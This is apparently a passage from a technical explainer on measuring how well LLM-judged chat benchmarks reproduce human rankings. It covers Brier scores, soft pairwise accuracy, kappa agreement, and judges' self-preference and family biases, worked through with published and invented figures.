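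where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the scores aren't normal, the share of bootstrap rounds in which model i came out ahead can serve as the forecast instead.

The outcome O<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the human ranking puts model i above model j and 0 if it doesn't. The pair-rank Brier score is the average squared error over all N pairs:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}\left(P_{ij}-O_{ij}\right)^2$$

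Lower scores are better. A benchmark scores 0 if it always assigns 100% probability to the correct ordering of a pair, 1 if it always assigns 100% to the wrong ordering, and 0.25 if it assigns 50% for every pair.

Squaring the errors removes any reason to exaggerate. If the true probability of an outcome is q, the expected loss from a forecast of p is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when p equals q. With unsquared errors, the best strategy would be to round every forecast to 0 or 1.

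### The score on the running example

WizardArena rates Claude 3 Haiku at 1342 and Command R+ at 1337. Both intervals are 10 points wide, so each rating has a standard error of about 2.55, and the difference has a standard error of 3.61. The forecast probability that Haiku is better is therefore Φ(5/3.61) ≈ 0.92. Chatbot Arena's voters put Command R+ ahead, so the loss is 0.92², or about 0.84. If the voters had preferred Haiku, the loss would have been less than 0.01.

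The 92% is the benchmark's confidence that Haiku is better than Command R+, not a predicted share of votes. A five-point lead corresponds to Haiku winning a predicted 50.7% of comparisons between the two. With enough prompts, a benchmark can be almost certain that one model is very slightly better than another. Li and colleagues say that the Brier score reflects the size of the difference between two models, but it also depends on the width of the intervals, because narrower intervals push the forecasts towards 0 or 1.

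The same calculation for every pair in the running example, leaving out the one that the human ratings tie, gives these losses:

| Pairs | Number | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, with a forecast close to 100% | 4 | 4.00 |
| Command R+ and Claude 3 Haiku (reversed) | 1 | 0.84 |
| Same order, forecast below 99% | 4 | 0.11 |
| Same order, forecast above 99% | 243 | 0.00 |

The total is 4.95 over 252 pairs, so WizardArena's Brier score is about 0.020. The five reversed pairs account for 98% of it.

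### The 2024 results

LMSYS published Brier scores for three benchmarks and for a sample of human votes, and Li and colleagues repeated the benchmark scores in their paper. All the scores cover the same 20 models. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and Kendall's τ.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Total loss over 190 pairs | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.07 | 13 | 19 |
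| 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes | 0.08 | 15 | Not published |
| MT-Bench | 0.09 | 17 | 34 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.11 | 21 | 21 |

For the second row, LMSYS drew 20,000 votes at random from comparisons between the 20 models and scored this sample as if it were another benchmark. The sample had about 2,000 votes per model, compared with more than 10,000 per model in the full ranking. Arena-Hard-Auto predicted the order in the full ranking about as well as these 20,000 human votes did.

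This doesn't make the benchmark more accurate than people. The reference ranking comes from human votes, and the full set of votes would beat both forecasters. The figure comes from a single random sample, and another sample could easily have changed it by more than its 0.01 gap from Arena-Hard-Auto. More votes would reduce most of the sample's errors, but more prompts would not remove a judge's bias.

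The choice of judge mattered much more than the choice of benchmark. Arena-Hard-Auto scored 0.064 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, slightly better than with GPT-4-Turbo (0.069), although its confidence agreement was six points lower. It scored 0.170 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.196 with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama-3-70B-Instruct did well as WizardArena's judge, so a judge that forecasts badly on one benchmark can forecast well on another with different prompts, models and opponents.

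The choice of prompts mattered as much. Li and colleagues twice replaced Arena-Hard-Auto's selected prompts with 500 picked at random from Chatbot Arena. The Brier scores were 0.215 and 0.162, compared with 0.069 for the selected prompts. The first random set still separated 75% of model pairs, but its forecasts were only a little better than forecasting 50% every time.

### Why MT-Bench beat AlpacaEval

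MT-Bench has a better Brier score than AlpacaEval, even though its confidence agreement is 27% to AlpacaEval's 83% and it reversed 13 more pairs. The better score is explained by how confident each benchmark was when it was wrong.

AlpacaEval's total loss is about one point per reversed pair, which is what it would be if every forecast were made with 100% confidence. MT-Bench's is half a point per reversed pair, and some of that must come from pairs it ordered correctly with low confidence. A wrong forecast adds 0.36 to the loss at 60% confidence and 0.98 at 99%, so MT-Bench's wide intervals reduced its loss.

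Wide intervals also add little penalty when the order is right. A correct forecast of 80% loses only 0.04, whereas confidence agreement gives it no credit. Two models with equally wide intervals that just touch are 2.77 standard errors apart, which gives a forecast of 99.7%. Many of the pairs that MT-Bench "could not separate" may therefore have had quite confident forecasts.

LMSYS also plotted each benchmark's forecasts against probabilities bootstrapped from the human votes. For many pairs whose order was nearly certain from the votes, MT-Bench's forecasts were spread across the middle of the scale. LMSYS called this underconfidence, meaning that MT-Bench was right more often than its probabilities implied. AlpacaEval was overconfident, with clusters of pairs for which its forecast and the bootstrapped probability were both near certainty but favored opposite models. Arena-Hard-Auto had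 few such pairs. None of the three followed the diagonal line that LMSYS expected from a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if its 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to distinguish cases that will turn out differently. A benchmark that assigned 50% to every pair, with the models listed in random order, would be calibrated but useless because it would have no discrimination.

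The Brier score combines the two. To see how, list each pair with the benchmark's preferred model first, so that every forecast is at least 50%, and group the pairs by forecast. If group k has n<sub>k</sub> pairs, a forecast of f<sub>k</sub> and a share o<sub>k</sub> of pairs in the human order, then

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,(f_k-o_k)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,o_k(1-o_k)$$

The first term measures miscalibration, and the second is the loss that would remain if the probabilities were corrected. Suppose one benchmark forecasts 75% for every pair and gets 75% right. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.188. Another forecasts 95% for every pair and gets 85% right. Its overconfidence adds 0.01 to its score, but the total is still lower, and therefore better, at 0.138 because it orders more pairs correctly. A developer who needs to know how far to trust a particular result should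 look at the first term separately.

WizardArena scores well despite poor calibration of this kind. It gave 247 of the 252 pairs a forecast above 99.8%. If those probabilities were right, we would expect fewer than 0.01 errors among them, but there were four. Doubling its margins would be reasonable if results on the same prompt are correlated, but that leaves the Brier score at 0.020 because most of the wrong forecasts stay close to 100%. The four errors aren't independent, though, since Llama-2-70B-Chat and Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral-DPO each appear in two of them. Twenty or so models are too few for a precise calibration curve, even though they form hundreds of pairs.

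### Easy pairs lower the average

Like τ and separability, the Brier score depends on the mix of close and distant pairs. In the running example, the 175 pairs whose human ratings are more than 40 points apart have a combined loss near zero. The other 77 untied pairs average 0.064, more than three times the overall score. Adding one very weak model to the list would lower the overall score from 0.020 to 0.018 without any change in the benchmark.

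WizardArena's 0.020 and Arena-Hard-Auto's 0.07 come from different sets of models, so they don't show which benchmark forecasts better.

### When the votes leave the outcome open

The Brier score treats the human order of every pair as certain, including pairs whose order the votes don't establish. The human intervals overlap for four of the five pairs that WizardArena reversed. For example, voters rated DeepSeek-LLM-67B-Chat four points above Llama-2-13B-Chat, but their intervals imply only a 74% probability that DeepSeek is better. WizardArena gave the opposite order a probability of 1, so it received the maximum penalty of 1 for that pair. On the 225 pairs whose order the votes do establish, its Brier score is 0.004, compared with 0.020 on all pairs.

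*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes the same limit for automatic measures of text quality: researchers can calculate a measure's error only against noisy human judgments, not against the true order of two systems.

Treating the outcome as certain also rewards overconfidence. An exact copy of Chatbot Arena's ratings and intervals would score 0.002 on the running example, because its intervals leave some doubt about the close pairs. The same ratings with zero-width intervals would score a perfect 0.

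### Soft pairwise accuracy

A statistic from machine translation replaces the certain outcome with a probability. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which compares how sure people and an automatic metric are about each pair of translation systems:

$$SPA = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^h_{ij}-p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

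N is now the number of systems. Each p is a one-sided p-value for the claim that system i is better than system j, calculated from human scores (h) or the metric's scores (m). A value near 0 is strong evidence for system i, a value near 1 is strong evidence for system j, and 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable.

The p-values come from a permutation test:

1. Calculate the difference between the two systems' average scores.
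2. For each source sentence, decide at random which of the two translations to assign to which system, and calculate the difference again.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random differences at least as large as the real one.

If a metric puts system i 10 points ahead and only 1% of the random differences reach 10 points, p is 0.01.

Plain pairwise accuracy gives each pair a 1 or a 0, but SPA allows partial credit:

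| Human p | Metric p | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the third row, the metric favors the same system as people do, but its confidence is far too high. In the fourth, the metric and people slightly favor different systems, and SPA scores this as near agreement.

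Thompson and colleagues tested SPA on 2022 and 2023 data from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs a competition for automatic metrics. For English to German in 2022, plain accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different scores, with five metrics tied on the same score, while SPA gave each metric a different score. SPA also changed less when they removed some of the translation systems, and with it they found 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics on average. As they acknowledge, nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics, so these results show that SPA is more consistent and more sensitive than plain accuracy, but not that it ranks the metrics more correctly.

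WMT adopted SPA for comparing whole systems in 2024 and kept it in 2025. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that GPT-4.1 had the highest score, 0.849, averaged over 14 language pairs. A control that was given only the source text, not the translation, scored 0.509, so a score of about 0.5 indicates no useful information. Switching to plain accuracy changed no metric's score by more than 0.033, and GPT-4.1's stayed at 0.849. The main difference was again in sensitivity, since SPA sorted the metrics into 20 significance groups and plain accuracy into 10.

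The 2026 competition also used SPA, and *Hy-MT3* (2026) gives the best system's score as 0.924, averaged over eight translation directions. This score is not evidence of progress since 2025, because the languages and the human scoring both differ. Raters now see three translations at once, according to WMT's task description (2026). IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* applies SPA to spoken language.

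With probabilities calculated from the published intervals instead of a permutation test, WizardArena's estimated SPA in the running example is about 0.97, slightly below its plain accuracy of 0.98 on the untied pairs. The five reversed pairs account for two-thirds of the lost credit. Most of the rest comes from pairs whose order is much more certain on WizardArena than on Chatbot Arena. For instance, WizardLM-70B-v1.0 and Llama-2-70B-Chat are one point apart on Chatbot Arena and 69 points apart on WizardArena, so the pair gets a credit of 0.60 even though both rankings put them in the same order.

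WizardArena may not deserve that penalty. In translation, people and metrics usually score the same sentences, so it is reasonable to expect similar confidence from both. A chat benchmark may have far more judgments per model than the site has votes, so its higher confidence could be justified. SPA would still penalize it until there were enough votes to show which model in the pair people prefer.

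## Agreement on single answers and the judge's biases

An automatic chat benchmark builds its ranking from thousands of verdicts on single answers, and developers often choose a judge by checking how many of those verdicts match people's. This answer-level agreement is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[v^J_i = v^H_i\right]$$

where v<sup>J</sup><sub>i</sub> and v<sup>H</sup><sub>i</sub> are the judge's and the human's verdicts on comparison i. The figure is easy to calculate and hard to interpret, because it depends on how the researchers treat ties and on how one-sided the comparisons are.

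### Ties and agreement by chance

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human judges on MT-Bench and found that the two agreed on 85% of the comparisons in which both named a winner. Agreement was 66% when they included ties and counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers. Part of the drop is due to chance, since a random guess matches the human verdict half the time with two options and a third of the time with three.

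Cohen's κ corrects for chance. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, give the formula as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_k\, q_k$$

P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, the same quantity as A. P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the two judges chose independently, where p<sub>k</sub> and q<sub>k</sub> are the shares of their verdicts in category k. A κ of 1 means full agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

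Suppose a benchmark compares a strong model with a weak anchor on 1,000 prompts. People prefer the strong model on 900 of them, the judge also prefers it on 900, and they give the same verdict on 840. This 84% agreement is only slightly above chance, because two judges who each picked the strong model at random nine times in ten would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). So κ is only 0.02/0.18 ≈ 0.11. If the two models were evenly matched, the same 84% agreement would give a κ of 0.68.

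Recent papers show the same effect. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on research tasks, with a language model deciding whether each item on a checklist passes. Two judges, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, marked the same 9,874 items and agreed on 92.8%. Both passed most items, which made chance agreement high, so κ was 0.72. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tried nine ways of reducing bias in five judges. The best combination reached 71.0% agreement with a κ of 0.55, which implies chance agreement of about 36%.

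| Comparison | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model against weak anchor (invented) | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |
| Evenly matched models (invented) | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Soumik's best set-up | 71% | 36% | 0.55 |
| Two AI judges in ARE-bench | 92.8% | 74.4% | 0.72 |

A low κ doesn't always mean a bad judge. If nearly every comparison has an obvious winner, P<sub>e</sub> is high and a handful of disagreements lowers κ a lot. Publishing the full table of verdicts, as Lin and colleagues do, is safer because readers can then calculate both figures. The ARE-bench result also concerns two AI judges, so it doesn't show whether either agrees with people.

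### How often people agree with each other

People disagree about answers too, so 100% agreement is not a realistic target for a judge. The usual comparison is the rate at which two humans agree. On MT-Bench, that rate was 81% excluding ties and 63% including them, slightly below GPT-4's agreement with humans in both cases. These figures were a major reason language-model judges gained acceptance.

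A judge can beat the human–human rate without any special insight. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time. The human–human rate is therefore not a ceiling. If it is h, and people's verdicts are independent, the highest agreement any judge could reach lies between

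$$h \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2h-1}}{2}$$

The lower value applies if people are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and the upper value applies if every comparison is equally contested. For h = 0.81, the limits are 81% and 89%. GPT-4's 85% was close to the best possible score for judging MT-Bench answers, whichever limit is more accurate.

In October 2025, Han and colleagues compared 54 judges' agreement with humans to the agreement between humans. Three expert annotators and each judge scored how well 1,994 answers matched a reference answer. The average κ between two humans was 0.801, and five of the judges had an average κ with the humans at least that high. The paper puts 27 judges in its top tier, using z-scores that measure each judge's distance from the human average. The count of five is easier to defend, because the z-scores don't fit the published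 human average. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has a z-score of +0.61 even though its κ of 0.798 is just below the human figure.

Checking an answer against a reference is also a different task from choosing which of two chat answers is more likeable. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the third-highest κ of the 54 judges, at 0.811, but was the worst of four judges at reproducing the human ranking on Arena-Hard-Auto.

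The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, turns the yardstick into a formal decision about whether a judge can replace human annotators. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items:

1. Leave out one person.
2. On each item, check whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining people.
3. Test whether the judge does at least as well as the person, after an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
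4. Repeat for every person. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

This is a fairer comparison than a fixed threshold such as 80%, since the difficulty of the items affects both the judge and the people. It can't be run on ordinary Chatbot Arena data, because each comparison there has only one vote, so there is no human–human agreement rate, and when the judge disagrees with a voter, either may be wrong.

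### Which errors change a ranking

As an earlier example showed, random errors need not change which of two models comes out ahead. A formula gives their exact effect. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on a share w of prompts, and the judge matches them with probability a, whichever model they prefer. Then the judge prefers A on a share

$$w_J = wa + (1-w)(1-a) = \tfrac12 + (2a-1)\left(w-\tfrac12\right)$$

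As long as the judge's accuracy a is above one half, random errors shrink the expected gap between the models to 2a − 1 times its original size but don't reverse it. If people prefer model A on 60% of prompts and the judge is right 65% of the time, the judge picks A on 53% of prompts on average. It would put A first about 91% of the time with 500 prompts, and more than 99% of the time with 2,000.

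Errors that favour one model can reverse a ranking even when the judge is usually right. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 550 of 1,000 prompts, and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time. It makes 200 errors. If 130 of them give A's wins to B and 70 give B's wins to A, A ends up with 490 wins and ranks below B.

A judge's errors can also be very one-sided without favouring any model. A judge that marked every answer down by the same amount would have a poor κ with people but still rank the models perfectly. In ARE-bench, the two judges disagreed on 715 items, and on 648 of those DeepSeek, the stricter judge, failed the agent's work while Qwen passed it. On the 20 tasks used to compare rankings, the two judges' rankings of seven models had a Spearman's ρ of 0.964, which corresponds to one swap between neighbouring models.

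### Evidence from comparing the two levels

Gao and colleagues asked whether developers can pick a benchmark's judge by its accuracy on single answers. They produced several rankings of 12 judges. Some were based on each judge's accuracy on sets of human verdicts, including MT-Bench's. Others were based on how closely each judge's ranking of models matched Chatbot Arena's.

The most informative comparison used AlpacaFarm, a collection of human preferences between answers. Gao and colleagues scored the judges on it twice, first by accuracy and then by combining each judge's verdicts into a ranking of models and correlating it with the human ranking. The prompts, answers and votes were identical, but the two methods put the judges in substantially different orders. The model-level result from AlpacaFarm was much closer to the results from Chatbot Arena, even though the models and prompts were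 different. So the mismatch comes from combining the verdicts, not just from using different data.

At the model level, the judges also ranked in a fairly similar order on different prompt sets. The paper reports a correlation of 0.98 between their ranks on AlpacaEval's prompts and on Arena-Hard-Auto's, but the correlation calculated from its printed ranks is 0.90. Qwen-2.5-72B moved the most, ranking eighth on one set and fourth on the other. A developer should therefore test a judge on the benchmark's own prompts if possible.

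*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem on a larger scale, scoring 48 judge set-ups by how well their rankings of models matched a ranking based on human votes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, cite it for the finding that how well a judge assesses single answers can differ from how well it ranks models.

*A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, also reports agreement on single answers and agreement on rankings separately, because they measure different things. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has 16,038 human preferences between answers from 20 models. The metrics are accuracy on single pairs and Spearman's ρ on the ranking of models. Accuracy on single pairs matters for a reward model, which scores individual answers while another model is in training, whereas a benchmark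 only needs to put the models' totals in the right order.

Han and Kim measured both levels on the same votes, which Gao and colleagues could not do with Chatbot Arena because the texts of the answers were not public in full. They took 4,000 comparisons between nine models from a later release and had five judges decide each one in both orders. A judge that changed its mind with the order got a tie. The human votes in the sample include no ties, so every tie counts as a disagreement. If voters chose the left and right answers equally often, κ is related to a, the judge's accuracy when it does pick a winner, and t, its share of ties, by

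$$\kappa = \frac{(1-t)(2a-1)}{1+t}$$

The third column below uses this formula, and the last follows from τ.

| Judge | κ | Estimated accuracy when it picks a winner | Kendall's τ | Reversed pairs, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 70% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 69% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 64% | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 63% | 0.67 | 6 |
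| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 54% | 0.17 | 15 |

All five values of κ are poor by the usual standards, but two of the judges still ranked the models almost as the voters did. The median τ was 0.67, although the researchers had predicted before the experiment that it would be above 0.8, so low agreement on answers is not generally harmless.

In this sample, the judges with higher κ also ranked the models better, so agreement on single answers helps somewhat in choosing a judge, especially in avoiding a very bad one. But Haiku and Sonnet differed by five points in accuracy and by four reversed pairs, and nobody could have predicted the second difference from the accuracy figures alone. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its result.

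The study also compared how many judge verdicts and how many human votes it takes to settle which of two models is better. On 23 pairs of models, the voters' favourite won at least 60% of the votes. Flash-Lite and Haiku each reproduced the voters' order on 22 of these pairs from samples of 25 verdicts, while human votes needed samples of 50 or more on eight pairs, so these two judges were steadier than individual voters. Sonnet failed to settle on the voters' order for 6 pairs, Opus for 8 and Luna for 16 at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

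To test whether random errors could explain the bad rankings, Han and Kim simulated judges with the same tie rates and accuracy as the real ones but with errors placed at random. Every real judge's τ fell within the simulated range. With nine models, τ can't distinguish a biased judge from a merely inaccurate one, so telling them apart requires looking at individual models.

### Decisiveness and bias

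*JuStRank* separates two ways in which a judge's win rates can depart from people's. Decisiveness is the tendency to exaggerate the gap between a better and a worse model. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, a decisive judge might prefer A 75% of the time. Bias is what remains for a particular model after allowing for this. In symbols, if f is a curve fitted to all pairs that predicts the judge's win rate from the human one, the bias for model i is the average over its opponents j of

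$$w^J_{ij} - f\left(w^H_{ij}\right)$$

Decisiveness in a judge is mostly welcome in a benchmark because it makes the models easier to separate without reordering them, whereas bias does reorder them. WizardArena's judge looks decisive, because it spreads the 23 models of the running example over almost twice as many rating points as the voters do.

The distinction helps with Han and Kim's figures for each company's models. They calculated how many more points of win rate each judge gave those models than the voters did:

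| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Flash-Lite's apparent preference for models from Google, its own company, probably comes mostly from exaggerating the voters' preferences. The voters' top four models all came from Google and OpenAI, and their bottom three from Anthropic, so a judge that exaggerated those preferences without favouring any company would show much the same pattern. Haiku, an Anthropic model, does show it, and Flash-Lite's preference for Google is only about three points stronger than Haiku's.

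Opus and Sonnet's preferences are harder to justify, because they favour Anthropic's models contrary to the voters' ranking. Both judges moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth. Luna has the strongest preference in the table, but it favours a competitor's models, so checking only for bias towards a judge's own family would miss it.

### Finding bias by model family

Self-preference is hard to measure because a good model may prefer its own answers when they really are better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, criticise earlier studies for confusing real differences in quality with bias, and Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Comparing the judge with human votes on the same answers removes most of this problem if the benchmark is meant to predict human preference.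 In September 2026, Arena reported that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. If people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, a 70% increase would mean that the model chose them 68% of the time.

Someone with only two published rankings can still make a rough check:

1. Rank the same models by human votes and by the judge.
2. Subtract each model's rank under the judge from its human rank. A positive shift means that the judge placed it higher than people did.
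3. Average the shifts within each family of models.
4. Repeat with a judge from another company.

Li and colleagues reported such shifts for Arena-Hard-Auto, using Chatbot Arena's ranking on hard prompts as the reference. They used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and then combined its verdicts with Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

| Model | Shift with GPT-4-Turbo | Shift with both judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0 | 0 |
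| GPT-4-0314 | +1 | +1 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 0 | −2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | +1 | −1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0314 | +1 | 0 |
| **Average, GPT models** | **+0.6** | **−0.4** |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1 | −1 |
| Claude 2.0 | −2 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | −1 | +3 |
| **Average, Claude models** | **−1.0** | **+0.5** |

The paper gives the Claude averages as −0.8 and +0.4. These seem to come from dividing the totals for four Claude models by five, the number of GPT models.

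With GPT-4-Turbo as the only judge, no GPT model fell and no Claude model rose. If the nine shifts had been assigned to the models at random, the Claude models would have done this badly in 3 of 126 possible assignments, or about 2% of the time. That is fair evidence of a small tilt towards GPT models. GPT-4-Turbo may just prefer a style of answer that GPT models share, so the tilt doesn't establish that it recognises related models. The reference ranking also reflects the voters' own taste in style.

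The running example shows no sign of the judge favoring its own model series. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one of three Llama models in the table. It ranked itself fifth, as the voters did. It ranked Llama-2-70B-Chat two places lower than the voters did and Llama-2-13B-Chat one place higher. On average, it ranked the three models 0.3 places lower than the voters did.

Rank shifts are a crude measure of bias because their size depends on how closely rated the nearby models are. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was 64 points ahead of the next model on Chatbot Arena, so a moderate bias against it would not have changed its rank. WizardArena cut that lead to 20 points, which the ranks don't show. Shifts within a fixed list also add up to zero if there are no ties, so when a judge moves one family up, other models must move down even if the judge isn't biased against them. Comparing win rates or ratings,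 as Han and Kim do, is better where they are available.

The obvious remedy is to leave out every comparison that involves a model from the judge's own family, but that would have removed between 31% and 63% of Han and Kim's sample.

### Combining judges

In Li and colleagues' results, combining two judges turned a tilt towards GPT models into a weaker tilt towards Claude models and improved the overall match with the human ranking. But the individual errors did not get smaller. Ignoring direction, the nine shifts add up to seven places with one judge and eight with two, and Claude 2.1 went from one place too low to three too high.

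Combining judges reduces bias to the extent that their biases differ. Soumik found that Gemini and Llama judges preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral, so a mixed panel could cancel out some of the length bias. A panel is less likely to cancel out formatting bias, the largest in that study, because the judges mostly favoured formatted answers.

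If k judges have biases of equal size, with an average correlation of c between them, their combined verdict is worth

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,c}$$

independent judges. A correlation of 0.44 is enough to reduce nine judges to two. Kohli's *Nine judges, two effective votes* (2026), which Han and Kim cite, found strongly correlated errors on a task about logical inference, and the best single judge did at least as well as the panel.

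Han and Kim got a similar result with chat answers. A majority vote of their five judges had a τ of 0.78 with the voters' ranking, lower than the 0.89 of Haiku or Flash-Lite alone, because three weaker judges could outvote two good ones.

Some developers who have no human votes treat agreement between judges as a sign that a result is right. Ding (2026) argues against this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, since models can agree because they share a bias or a memorised shortcut. Han and Kim tested the idea on 23 pairs of models whose order human votes had established. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were right about 22, as each had been alone. Haiku and Luna agreed on only 8 pairs and were right about 7, whereas Luna alone had been right about 7 of the 14 pairs it separated. A second judge can therefore expose an unreliable one, but it leaves most comparisons undecided.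 It adds nothing when both judges are good or share the same mistake.

On single answers, the judges often contradicted voters on the same comparisons. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the comparisons in which all three picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. In Arena's study of 12 judges, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time even when all 12 chose the same answer. Either the judges share a bias or many voters made odd choices, and one vote per comparison isn't enough to tell which. Han and Kim lean towards thinking that odd votes explain much of the disagreement, because the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about whole models.

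They recommend collecting a small set of human verdicts to find out which judge suits the task. The number needed depends on how close the judges' accuracies are. Distinguishing a judge with Haiku's 69% accuracy from one with Luna's 54% takes about 160 comparisons, while distinguishing Haiku from Sonnet, at 64%, takes about 1,400. Both figures assume that the judges' errors are independent and give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level.
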